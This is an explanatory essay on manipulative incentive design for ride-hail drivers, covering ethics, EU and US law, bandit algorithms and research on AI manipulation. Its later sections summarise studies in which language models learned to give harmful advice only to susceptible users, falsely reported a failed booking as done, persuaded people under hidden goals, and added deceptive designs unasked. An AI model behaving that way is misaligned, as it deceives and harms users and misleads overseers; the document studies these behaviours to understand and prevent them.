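Cass Sunstein's *Manipulation As Theft* (2022) gives two grounds for calling manipulation wrong. The Kantian ground is that manipulation, like lying, takes away people's agency and fails to respect their right to run their own lives. The welfare ground is that people usually know more about their own lives than outsiders do, so replacing their choices with an outsider's tends to make them worse off. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives the same two grounds and argues that people who accept either one should agree that manipulation is wrong.

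Both grounds usually count against keeping a tired driver at work by playing on his dislike of falling short of a goal. When the influence helps him, only one does. Suppose an app is designed to get exhausted drivers to go home. After ten hours, it congratulates each driver on beating his earnings goal for the day, which it has just invented and set slightly below what he has made. He feels satisfied, logs off and sleeps. His welfare has probably improved, but the app has still steered him with an invented goal instead of telling him that he had been driving for ten hours.

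The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation notes that hardly anyone thinks manipulation is wrong only because it does harm. Showing that a well-meant nudge helps people doesn't settle whether it wrongs them. Loss of autonomy can't easily explain every case either. In one of the entry's examples, a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into sticking to her decision. The friend seems to support her autonomy, yet an honest way of helping would have been better. One possible answer is that the friend undermines her autonomy briefly but protects it in the long run.

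The welfare argument is also weaker than usual against a ride-hail platform, because the platform may know more than the driver about where passengers are and what the next hour will pay. But it knows much less about how alert he feels or who is waiting for him at home, so it has good reason to share what it knows and leave the decision to him.

Payment matters more to the welfare objection to manipulation than to the Kantian one. If a misleading countdown gets a driver to accept $20 for work that costs him $15 in tiredness, he comes out $5 ahead, and a strict welfarist may see little wrong with that. A Kantian would still object, because coming out ahead doesn't mean he agreed to be misled.

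Most philosophers think that good enough reasons can outweigh the wrong of manipulation. The Stanford entry gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. It also allows that manipulation may not be wrong at all in some settings, such as bluffing in a game. Poker players accept bluffing when they sit down to play, and they can all bluff one another. Drivers have agreed to nothing like that, even if, as a platform might argue, everyone expects companies to nudge their workers. Shorter waits for passengers are also a weak excuse if the platform could achieve them by paying drivers more.

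A moral wrong need not be illegal. Sunstein suggests that lawmakers begin by banning only the most egregious forms of manipulation, while making clear that these may not count as fraud or deception. The European Union has taken a similar approach.

### The EU ban on harmful manipulation

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, bans manipulation only when it meets several conditions at once. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain each condition and advise authorities to interpret the bans narrowly, partly because the fines are so high. The guidelines are not binding. The EU's Court of Justice has the final say (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial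 intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025).

Streeter was in Florida, where the Act doesn't apply. But suppose an app showed the same message today to a driver in Tallinn, Estonia.

The Act protects a driver only if someone has sold, introduced or used an AI system. A fixed rule that subtracts the driver's earnings from the next round sum probably doesn't count as one, while a multi-armed bandit that learned to pick the round-sum prompt probably does. So two drivers could see identical screens and only one would have any protection under the Act.

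The system must also use a technique that is subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. The Commission's examples of subliminal techniques include misdirection, which means drawing attention to one thing so that people overlook another. The driver can read the log-off message, so it isn't subliminal in the ordinary sense, but a lawyer could argue that a large "$330" misdirects him when he ought to be thinking about how long he has been awake.

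"Purposefully manipulative" fits better. The Commission applies it to techniques designed to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice, and says they typically exploit cognitive biases. Despite the word "purposefully", no human has to intend this, because a system can learn manipulative techniques by itself. The guidelines are therefore stricter than the philosophers who require intent, since a company couldn't defend itself by saying that the bandit algorithm selected the prompt. The guidelines exempt systems whose manipulative behavior is incidental, provided the company has taken suitable precautions. A company would struggle to claim this exemption for a prompt the software selected because it kept people working.

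The message must then materially distort behavior, which means it must more than slightly impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and lead to a choice they wouldn't otherwise have made. Two points from the Commission help the driver. It thinks an informed decision includes understanding how the AI system may affect one's behavior, which few drivers could explain. It also cites consumer cases in which the Court of Justice held that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts people's decisions.

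Authorities would normally consider the average member of the group the system targets. They could overlook the message's effect if it keeps only a few drivers working much longer, because the average driver would hardly change his behavior. But the guidelines let authorities look at specific individuals when a system tailors its influence to each person.

Finally, the distorted behavior must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A complaint about the log-off message would most likely fail here, because a few extra minutes of work and a slightly later breakfast are not significant harm. The Commission looks at how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether small effects add up. Harm to other people also counts, such as an injury to a passenger or pedestrian caused by an exhausted driver.

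The company must also have been able to foresee the harm. The Commission's examples of beneficial systems include software that detects drowsiness in drivers and tells them to rest. A platform that had such software but kept sending log-off messages to drivers it had identified as drowsy would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen a crash.

### Poverty, debt and susceptibility

The Act also bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities. This ban doesn't require impairment of informed decision-making, but it does require material distortion and significant harm, and it covers only vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. According to the Commission, the last category includes extreme poverty and can include temporary unemployment, heavy debt or migration status. The category leaves out loneliness, which anyone might experience.

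Suppose software learned that drivers with heavy debts would keep working for the smallest bonuses, and used their debts to decide whom to push to work through the night. If that was likely to injure someone, the second ban might apply. A system that finds the drivers who most dislike falling short doesn't exploit a listed vulnerability, unless that dislike overlaps with one, so those drivers would have to rely on the first ban.

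EU consumer law protects shoppers more readily than drivers. It prohibits misleading and aggressive practices without requiring significant harm, so an online store can break the law by misleading people about being €10 short of free delivery. A driver is working when the log-off message appears, so he can't easily claim a consumer's protection against it. The EU's Digital Services Act also bans manipulative screen designs on online platforms, but it probably doesn't cover Uber's service, which the Court of Justice classified as transport in 2017.

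### Undue pressure on platform workers

The EU has separate rules for people who find work through apps. *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, bars platforms from using automated systems in a way that "puts undue pressure on platform workers" or otherwise endangers their safety or health. A breach does not require significant harm, and platforms can commit one even if everything they tell workers is true.

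Its two weaknesses are that the directive doesn't define "undue pressure" and that a single prompt with a working "Go offline" button is mild pressure. A prompt that returned every five minutes or appeared after eleven hours of driving would be a better case, as would the threat of a lower rating. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) report in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that drivers in a dozen countries told Human Rights Watch they had accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk.

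The rule on pressure also protects only people who have an employment relationship or whom the law treats as having one. Under the directive, if the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. A driver who really is self-employed gets no protection from the rule, although he may see the same prompt and be just as tired.

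Other parts of the directive cover both groups. Platforms may not process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state, or use other personal data to infer it. This would stop a platform from guessing which drivers feel anxious about money tonight. It is less clear whether the ban would cover loss aversion, which Opitz and colleagues measured from their survey, since that might be a lasting trait rather than a "state".

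Platforms must also tell workers which kinds of decisions their automated systems make or support. For systems that significantly affect earnings, working time or safety, they must explain the main factors, how much each counts and how a worker's behavior influences the result. Software that sets individual bonuses would almost certainly fall under this duty. A company could argue that a log-off prompt doesn't significantly affect anyone's working time, in which case it would only have to disclose that such a system exists. That argument would be hard to make if the company's own tests showed that the prompt lengthened shifts.

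Data protection authorities enforce the rules on data and transparency where personal data is involved, and can impose fines up to the maximum set by the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Each country sets its own penalties for breaking the rule on undue pressure.

### Who met the December deadline

A directive tells governments what their national laws must achieve, so a driver generally can't enforce it against a company until his country has acted. Governments had until December 2, 2026, and all but four missed the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026). *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (János Haász, 2026) lists the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had carried out parts of the directive,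 and Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status.

Elsewhere, progress varied widely. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that hadn't even published a draft. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) describes how the upper house of Germany's parliament had urged the government to produce one. *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (Szabová, 2026) reports that the Czech government had published a draft and expected its main provisions to take effect on January 1, 2027.

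On the day of the deadline, a Commission vice-president urged governments to adopt the rules "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). The Court of Justice can fine countries that are late. Simet and Bacciarelli point out that in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for delays in adopting the directive that protects whistleblowers.

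Drivers in the other countries have some protection. In August 2026, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for using automated systems to dismiss drivers, even though the Netherlands hadn't yet implemented the directive. But losing an account is a much clearer harm than working an extra hour because of a prompt.

### False earnings claims in the United States

American regulators have mostly acted against false or misleading promises of pay. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, has treated gig workers as consumers whom that ban protects. In 2017, Uber agreed to pay $20 million to settle FTC charges that the company had exaggerated what drivers could earn.

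Lyft's October 2024 settlement, in which it agreed to a $2.1 million penalty, is more relevant to real payments. The government alleged that Lyft overstated what most drivers made by as much as 30%, because its advertised hourly earnings were based on the top fifth of drivers and included tips.

The complaint also covered "earnings guarantees", such as $975 for completing 45 rides in a weekend. If a driver's fares came to less than the guarantee, Lyft paid the difference. A driver who made $900 would get another $75, and one who made $1,000 would get nothing extra. Many drivers thought the $975 was a bonus on top of their fares. Lyft paid what the guarantee promised, but the government said it hadn't made the terms clear enough. A company can therefore face legal action over a real payment if people misunderstand what they stand to gain.

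The same reasoning could apply to the log-off message. Under the FTC's approach, a literally true statement can be deceptive if it leaves reasonable people with a false impression that affects their choices, so the message might be deceptive if many drivers took $330 for a bonus threshold. If they understood that it was just a round number, the agency would have to argue that the message was unfair, which requires showing substantial injury that drivers couldn't reasonably avoid and that wasn't outweighed by benefits. Uber would point to the "Go offline" button to argue that drivers could avoid any injury.

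Some state legislators have considered regulating pay that software sets separately for each person. In 2025, Colorado legislators considered but didn't pass a bill to stop companies from using surveillance data to set individual wages. Such a ban could affect bonuses based on what a company has learned about a particular driver. It wouldn't affect the log-off message, which doesn't change anyone's pay.

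### Which rules reach a true message

The table applies these rules to a lie about demand, the log-off message and the 40-trip bonus. It is an interpretation of the rules and includes no court decisions.

| Rule | False claim of high demand | Log-off message | 40-trip bonus with accurate terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, manipulation | Yes, if an AI system makes the claim and significant harm is likely | Possible on the same conditions, but harm is hard to show | Unlikely, unless the system exploits drivers' misjudgments and endangers them |
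| AI Act, vulnerability | Only if it exploits age, disability or a situation such as poverty | Same | Same |
| Platform Work Directive, undue pressure | Employees only, if it pressures or endangers them | Employees only, more likely if repeated or shown to tired drivers | Employees only, if it pushes them into unsafe hours |
| FTC, deception | Yes | Only if drivers misunderstand the figure | No |

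American law depends mainly on whether drivers have a false belief that affects their choices, so the lie is the easiest case. The two European laws can apply to a true message that drivers understand, but the AI Act requires significant harm, and the directive's rule on pressure covers only employees.

The 40-trip bonus is the hardest of the three to challenge, although it is the only one that can cost a driver $78 in a week. Laws that set a minimum rate per trip or hour would protect drivers better than any rule about manipulation, because they limit how much a platform can cut ordinary pay to fund the bonus.

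## What happens when an AI system designs the incentive

A multi-armed bandit algorithm could settle on the log-off message without anyone having thought about loss aversion. In an invented example, staff at a ride-hail company write three messages for drivers who try to stop, and the algorithm looks for the one that adds the most minutes online. A neutral total ("You've made $320 today") adds 4 minutes on average. An honest forecast of what the driver would earn in the next hour adds 6. An alert that the driver is $10 short of $330 adds 11. After a few thousand tries, the algorithm sends the alert to almost everyone.

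The software records only how often it has sent each message and how many minutes drivers worked afterward. Those records would look the same whether the message made drivers feel a loss, reminded them of a target they had set themselves, or led them to expect a bonus that didn't exist, so the company can't tell from them if the message is manipulative.

Personalization makes this worse for some drivers. Suppose a quarter of them hate falling just short of a round number, and the alert adds 35 minutes to their shifts. It adds only 3 minutes for everyone else, and the other two messages affect all drivers equally. If the software can tell the groups apart, perhaps from how they reacted to earlier alerts, it will send the alert to the susceptible quarter and the honest forecast to the rest. The average added time rises from 11 minutes to about 13. Most drivers are better off because they now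 get useful information, but the alert still goes to the drivers it affects most. An inspector who checked messages at random would find about three honest forecasts for every alert.

### Adding the driver's interest to the objective

The company could change what the software maximizes. Suppose it asks drivers the next day how many of the extra minutes they regret working, and scores each message as

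minutes added − *w* × minutes regretted,

where *w* is the weight it gives to regret.

| Message | Minutes added | Minutes regretted | Score if *w* = 0.5 | Score if *w* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral total | 4 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Earnings forecast | 6 | 1 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Near-target alert | 11 | 8 | 7.0 | 4.6 |

At a weight of 0.5, the alert still scores higher than the forecast. The forecast scores higher only when *w* is above about 0.71, so including a term for the driver's interest isn't enough if its weight is too small.

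Personalization also raises the weight needed to stop the alert. Suppose all the regret about the alert comes from the susceptible quarter of drivers, who each regret 32 of their 35 extra minutes. At *w* = 0.8, the alert scores 9.4 for these drivers and the forecast 5.2, so they keep getting the alert until the weight reaches about 0.94. The required weight is higher because the alert's weak effect on the other drivers no longer counts against it once they get the forecast instead. A weight that would stop the alert if everyone got the same message can therefore be too low to protect the susceptible drivers.

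Uber's Tarot system already scores incentives with a weighted sum of predicted outcomes, but regret isn't among the outcomes Uber lists.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Philosophers wrote most definitions of manipulation with human manipulators in mind. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, start instead from systems that influence people in ways their designers never planned. They identify four things a definition might include (incentive, intent, covertness and harm) and ask how to measure them, but don't settle on a single definition.

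A system has an incentive to influence people in ways that increase its reward during training. To find such incentives, researchers can draw a diagram with arrows from the system's action to whatever it affects, and from there to the reward. If a path to the reward runs through someone's state of mind, the system has an incentive to change that state of mind. In the invented example, one path to minutes online runs from the alert through the driver's reference point, and another runs from the forecast through his beliefs about the next hour. The software has an incentive to send either message, so researchers can't use the diagram to distinguish manipulation from honest information unless someone also decides which paths are acceptable.

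A language model may imitate manipulative writing in its training data even if nothing in its training objective rewards manipulation, so examining the objective isn't enough to rule manipulation out.

Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if people can understand it as planning or reasoning about how its behavior affects some objective. They stress that this implies nothing about whether the system has a mind, and doesn't excuse its designers. One possible test is whether the system would act differently if its actions had different effects. The bandit passes this test in a weak sense, because it would stop sending the alert if the alert stopped lengthening shifts.

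If the definition left out intent, it would count the bandit's first use of the alert as manipulation, which seems odd because the bandit is only exploring. By the thousandth use, it is repeating something that has worked. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that intent could also be attributed to a system based on its designers' aims, the product's purpose, or the effects the designers could have foreseen. This would cover the bandit more easily, since its designers set it to lengthen shifts.

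Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. Their view is close to that of Susser and colleagues and has the same difficulty with people who nag or tempt others openly. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, treat covertness as a good but imperfect proxy for manipulation.

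A narrower definition in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) requires the system to steer people covertly toward an objective hidden from them. The near-target alert might not meet this definition, since drivers know the company wants to keep them on the road.

To measure harm, researchers need to know how the person would have fared without the influence. This is very hard for a news feed, because nobody knows what a reader would have believed without it. It is easier for a log-off prompt, which the company can test in a randomized trial. Someone must still judge whether 11 more minutes of work and a few more dollars left a driver worse off.

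Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people what they want, such as how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and later asking whether they approve of any change. A ride-hail app could ask drivers at the start of a shift when they hope to finish. The answers would be a better target than minutes online, although the company would often have a financial reason to ignore them.

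### Steering people with one-cent rewards

The experiments closest to incentive design used tiny payments. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, had people choose 100 times between two squares on a screen. A smiley face meant they had earned a cent. Before each choice, software decided whether each square would pay. The software was meant to make people prefer one square, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each over the session, so neither was better overall.

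The researchers first trained a neural network on the choices of 484 people who had done the task without an adversary, until it could predict what a person would do next. They then used this network as a simulated person to train a second system, which was rewarded whenever the network chose the target square. When they tried the second system on 157 real people, those people chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with 50% for an even split.

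In simulations, the system first placed rewards on the target square. Once the simulated person was mostly choosing that square, the system assigned rewards to the other square when he was unlikely to choose it, so those rewards were used up without his seeing them. The money was real and nothing on the screen was false, but people saw a misleading sample of what each square paid. The method depended on learning from human choices. A system trained instead against a standard learning algorithm steered the simulated person to the target only 58% of the time.

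A second experiment by Dezfouli and colleagues shows how much the software's behavior depends on its objective. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units of money and could give some to the software. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the software decided how much to return. They trained one version to earn as much as possible and another to make both sides' total earnings equal. The first version repaid generously at the start to gain people's trust, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. The second repaid more, people invested more as the game went on, and the final gap in earnings was smaller.

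Both versions used early repayments to influence how much people invested later. A fairer objective changed who benefited, but the software was still steering people who didn't know its goal.

The software doesn't always need information about the individual. In a third experiment, people had to press a key for one shape and not press it for another. A system that only changed the order of the shapes, without seeing anyone's responses, raised the average number of errors from 9.5 to 11.7.

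Later work suggests that a simpler program can do as well. In *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe their winning entry in a competition based on the two-choice task, again with 25 one-cent rewards on each side. They wrote the program by hand around the idea that people are drawn to regular patterns. It paid out on the target side at regular, gradually lengthening intervals as long as a person stayed there, and broke the pattern when they tried the other side. The 262 people who faced it chose the target side 69.8% of the time, almost the same rate as with the trained system of 2020.

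Following the pattern cost people money. Those who split their choices fairly evenly collected 28 rewards on average, while the rest collected 24.6, no better than the roughly 25 they would have earned by choosing at random.

The competition's organizers wanted to learn whether mathematical models of choice could shape behavior better than psychological principles, as they explain in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*. In *Towards Choice Engineering* (2025), they concluded that the models were more effective. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with a winning program built on a psychological principle. But the competition had separate tracks for fixed reward schedules and for schedules that reacted to each person, so the two accounts may rest on different comparisons.

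Shani-Narkiss and colleagues put the effect at 1.16 standard deviations, which is very large for this field. They cite an analysis that found an average effect of only 0.04 for nudges after correcting for publication bias. But the people in the competition could base their choices only on the rewards. A driver deciding whether to keep driving also knows how tired he is, what last Friday was like and what other drivers are saying, so a company would probably find him harder to steer.

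### Learning which users to mislead

Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied something close to the personalized alert in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model acted as a therapist, and users told it they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs. Most users rewarded sound advice, but a few, whom the researchers call "gameable", rewarded encouragement to give in.

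Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage the harmful behavior with them and gave appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. The researchers had described the gameable users to the model as gullible or overdependent, but report that the result held without that description. Nobody told the model to look for vulnerable people, but treating them differently earned it more approval.

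The model did no worse on standard tests of flattery and toxic language after this training, which makes sense because the tests didn't contain the cues that set off the bad advice. Reading conversations at random isn't a reliable check either. With 2% of users affected, someone who reads 50 conversations has about a 36% chance of seeing none from those users.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding standard safety training data, even as three-quarters of the mix, improved the model's test scores but had little effect on the harmful advice. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data helped in some settings. In one, the model was supposed to book a trip with a tool that always failed, and the user couldn't see the failure. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through. Adding the filter stopped the lying, but the model learned to talk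 people out of the trip instead, for example by bringing up the weather.

The obvious weakness is that other language models played the users. The researchers argue that their results matter as long as a small share of real people give ratings like these, which is plausible. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, which found a milder version of the problem with real people. In that study, models trained on human ratings got better at convincing evaluators that wrong answers were right.

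The therapy result points to a risk with the regret survey in the invented example. If the company instead asked drivers to rate each message as soon as they saw it, the drivers who most enjoy reaching a round number might rate the alert highly. The software would then treat their susceptibility to the alert as evidence that it was good for them.

### How often a model manipulates, and how well it works

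More recent experiments have studied real people. The largest, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini.

Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky fund, or chose between two invented food supplements. About a third then read cards arguing for one side. The others discussed the subject with the model, which had secret instructions to push them toward one option. One version of the instructions listed specific manipulative tactics to use. The other gave only the hidden goal and prohibited deceiving anyone or making up facts. Afterward, participants gave their opinion again and decided whether to act on it, for instance by signing a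 petition or staking part of a bonus.

The study measures how often the model manipulated separately from how well its influence worked. For the first measure, another language model searched the replies for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the instructions called for manipulation, and in 8.8% when they gave only the hidden goal. These figures cover only the policy conversations. They don't show how often the model manipulates people in ordinary use, because it had a hidden goal under both sets of instructions.

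The second measure compares the model with the cards:

| Subject | Changes in opinion | Willingness to act |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | Both versions of the model beat the cards | More people staked a bonus, but no clear difference in requests for financial advice |
| Public policy | Both versions beat the cards | More people signed a petition, but no clear difference in donations |
| Health | Mixed: telling the model to manipulate changed more minds, but the version with only a hidden goal was worse than the cards at strengthening existing preferences | No clear difference |

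On public policy, the only subject with both measures, the version told to manipulate used manipulative tactics more than three times as often but was not detectably more effective. Akbulut and colleagues reasonably conclude that counting these tactics is a poor way to predict how far people will change their minds.

People were less likely to move toward the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. These are correlations, and a model may well appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting.

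The measure of "how well it works" doesn't distinguish someone who changed his mind because the model explained a fund clearly from someone the model frightened, which is why the researchers call it "persuasive efficacy." They suggest that the model may have done so well in finance partly because conversation helped people understand the details. Results also differed by country, most often between India and the other two, so a platform shouldn't assume that a test in Boston will predict how drivers respond in Bangalore.

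The near-target alert doesn't fit any of the eight tactics. It contains no threat, promise, deadline or mention of other people. A company could screen its messages for all eight tactics and still send it.

### Effects after a day and a week

In *When LLMs Manipulate* (October 2026), Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues studied whether effects last. They had 120 people each do twelve tasks with advice from a language model. Some of the advice was neutral. The rest invoked experts, created a sense of urgency, claimed that most people agreed, or appealed to the common good. The researchers generated these versions deliberately, so the study doesn't measure how often models write this way unprompted.

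The researchers combined compliance, trust and emotional reaction into a score from 0 to 1. Advice that invoked experts scored highest, at 0.58, compared with 0.22 for neutral advice. The researchers checked again after 24 hours and after a week, when a separate score for how much of the effect remained was 0.61 for advice that invoked experts and 0.57 for urgent advice.

Neutral advice also scored 0.32 after a week, so a good part of what the measure captures isn't manipulation. Each person saw every kind of advice in the same session, which makes it hard to tell which kind caused a change a week later.

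Some of the statistics are inconsistent. The paper gives the correlation between the strength of the manipulation and the main score as 0.71 in one place and 0.90 in another. It also reports that the type of advice explained 41% of the relevant variation in that score, but the test result beside that figure implies about 19%. The finding that wording affected people's immediate reactions is believable, but the evidence that the effects last is much weaker, and it isn't strong enough to predict how long a driver would keep responding to an alert.

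### Manipulative features nobody asked for

Language models can also design manipulative screens. In *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked four models to write the code for 15 common parts of an online store, such as a shopping cart, a sale banner and a page for canceling a membership. The instructions never mentioned deception. Trained designers checked all 1,080 results for deceptive designs, often called dark patterns.

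With no goal stated, 52.5% of the results contained at least one. When the instructions listed business goals, such as maximizing sales and time on the site, the share rose to 68.3%. A list of principles meant to serve users brought it down only to 46.7%, which wasn't a statistically significant improvement. Those principles covered usability, such as making functions visible and tasks efficient. A button that makes it very easy to spend more money can satisfy all of them, so they were a poor substitute for the user's interests.

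Many of the cancellation pages used a loss frame, listing the benefits a member would lose. One warned that anyone who later rejoined might not get the current discounts. Some offered only a button to pause the membership. The models also often made one button more prominent than the others, as Uber did with "Keep driving".

These percentages depend on a broad definition of deception. About a fifth of the problems found were bright colors that the designers judged to be steering people, and another tenth were missing information, usually about privacy, which a real site might provide elsewhere. The designers disagreed a lot at first and reached good agreement only after refining their rules. No customers used the pages, so the study didn't measure whether the designs changed what people did. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are no longer new. The rise from 52.5% to 68.3%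 is more informative than either figure alone, because the designers applied the same rules in both cases.

Chen and colleagues then tried other instructions on two of the models and six of the page elements. The share of results with deceptive designs was 54.2% with no stated goal, 48.6% with an instruction to avoid deception, and 38.9% with a list of human values such as welfare, informed consent and autonomy. The differences weren't statistically significant overall. With the list of values, Gemini's deceptive results fell from 22 out of 36 to 11, while DeepSeek-V3's stayed at 17.

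The same paper describes an earlier study by Krauß and colleagues in which 20 people used ChatGPT to build shopping pages. Every page contained at least one dark pattern, and ChatGPT gave no warning about them. Someone who asked a model for a screen that keeps drivers online might likewise get a highlighted button and a warning about lost earnings without requesting either.

### Few tests of pay itself

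Most of this research concerns conversation or screen design. The two-choice experiments paid people real money, but only a cent at a time, and the software controlled when people got paid, not what work they had to do. Opitz and colleagues let an algorithm assign pay schemes to online workers, but people had written the schemes. The language model in the Beijing trial wrote messages about saving energy and did not set anyone's pay. None of these studies had a language model invent a bonus that people then worked under.

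Results from the chatbot experiments may not carry over to bonuses. A person can argue with a chatbot or ask it for evidence, but a driver can only accept or ignore a bonus. The experiments also lasted one session, whereas a driver may see new offers every week for years. He could learn to ignore them, as new drivers seem to learn where to find fares, but the software would also be learning about him.

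A pay scheme can also do harm without any manipulative wording. Under the plan that pays $10 a trip plus $100 for completing 40 trips, a driver who completes 40 costs the company $12.50 a trip, and one who stops at 39 costs it $10. If a company told a system to find the bonus plan with the lowest cost per trip, the system would favor thresholds that many drivers work extra to reach but narrowly miss. It could find such thresholds from past trip records alone. The offer could be clear and every payment correct, and someone checking only the text would find nothing wrong.

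## How a model could check its own incentive designs

A language model that drafts an incentive scheme often has information that someone reading only the finished text lacks, including the company's instructions, the objective, the versions it rejected and perhaps some data on the people who will see the result. The company could have the model check the draft before sending anything.

The model can't just look up whether a draft is manipulative, because philosophers disagree about the definition. But each definition makes some fact about the scheme important, and the model can ask about those facts without deciding which philosopher is right:

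1. Whose objective does the scheme serve? The model writes down what the company gains, what the worker gains, and whether the worker ever wanted help with this goal. Klenk's objection to choosing an influence only because it works is behind this question.
2. How much of the effect would survive if the money stayed and the framing went? Here the model compares the draft with the plainest accurate version of the same offer.
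3. Does the scheme depend on the person making a mistake? In Noggle's account, that could mean believing something false, giving a fact too much weight, or acting against one's own judgment.
4. Would it still work if the company explained it, and would people approve of it then? The first half comes from definitions based on hidden influence, and the second asks for informed endorsement.
5. Who is hurt most? Most definitions leave this out, because an influence can be manipulative and harmless. But an acceptable average can hide a few people who lose a lot.

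Adding the answers into a single score would be a mistake, because very clear terms could then offset the danger a scheme poses to a few exhausted drivers.

A company can measure the second answer with a trial that shows some people nothing, some the plain version and some the full version. In the invented trial where a plain earnings total added 4 minutes to a shift and the near-target alert added 11, the framing accounts for 7 of the 11 minutes, or 64%. A high share is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove manipulation. Clear wording can also make a good offer more effective, and the minority of workers who chose loss-framed pay after trying both versions evidently wanted the extra motivation.

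### The last $10

Suppose a driver has made $320 and wants to stop. Business is slow and he is earning $12 an hour, so another $10 would take him 50 minutes. He values an hour of rest at $15, which means that 50 minutes of driving costs him $12.50 of rest. Without a target, staying is worth

$10 − $12.50 = −$2.50,

and he goes home.

Now the log-off message appears and makes $330 his reference point. Suppose each dollar below it counts for 4/3 of an ordinary dollar, the same weight as in the earlier example of Farber's model. Staying now seems to be worth

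4/3 × $10 − $12.50 = $0.83,

so he keeps driving. His pay, the traffic and his tiredness are the same as before. By the valuation he had a minute earlier, he loses $2.50.

The same arithmetic shows which drivers the message can affect. Call the value of the lost rest *R* and the weight on the missing money *w*. A driver with *R* below $10 would have stayed anyway, and one with *R* above $10 × *w* leaves anyway. The message changes the decision only for those in between, and the most any of them can lose is

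$10 × (*w* − 1).

That is $3.33 with a weight of 4/3 and $10 with a weight of 2. Drivers who are more sensitive to shortfalls are therefore easier to keep on the road and can also lose more each time.

If the company keeps a quarter of each fare, passengers pay $13.33 for the driver to receive $10, and the company gets $3.33. It could have offered him a $3 bonus for staying. The extra work would then have been worth $13 to him, more than the $12.50 his rest was worth, and the company would still have made 33 cents. By sending the message instead, the company gets the same 50 minutes of work and saves $3. In practice the bonus would cost more than this, because some drivers who were going to stay anyway would collect it. For any draft, though, a model can still check whether the company could have paid for the same result, and if so, why it isn't paying.

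### A driver who chose the number

Another driver has the same hourly earnings and values rest the same way, but he typed in a target of $330 at the start of his shift because his rent is due. He has lost count of his earnings and is about to stop $10 short. That $10 had a weight of 4/3 for him before any message appeared, so staying is worth 83 cents more to him than going home, and the reminder helps him slightly.

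If the company can't tell the two drivers apart, it can ask how common each kind is. Let *q* be the share who had already chosen the target, among the drivers the message keeps on the road. The message breaks even for drivers as a group when

0.83*q* = 2.50(1 − *q*),

which gives a *q* of 75%. If fewer than three in four had chosen $330 themselves, the message costs these drivers more than it gives them. Drivers who had a target and were keeping count don't help its case, because they would have stayed without it.

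A company is unlikely to find that three-quarters of its drivers are aiming for the next round number above their earnings. But it doesn't need to estimate the share, because it can let drivers enter a target and show the reminder only to those who did.

The table applies all five questions to these two drivers and to the $3 bonus. The entries on disclosure are guesses.

| Question | Message, no target of his own | Message, target he set himself | Plain $3 bonus |
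|---|---|---|---|
| Whose objective? | The company's | His and the company's | The company's, but it pays him |
| Effect left without the framing | None | Nearly all, since a plain reminder would do | All |
| Does it need a mistake? | Yes, if the extra weight is one | Only if the target was one | No |
| What if the company explains it? | Some would leave, and many might object | Little change | Little change |
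| Who is hurt most? | Tired drivers who hate falling short | Drivers whose target ignored how tired they would be | Tired drivers who badly need money |

The calculation's weak point is that it treats the driver's valuation before the message as the right one. Someone could argue that the message made him notice how much he would dislike stopping at $320. The model can't refute that with arithmetic, but it can show that his decision changes because of a number the company supplied, and that any weight above 1.25 is enough to change it. The company then has to explain why it thinks the number matters to him.

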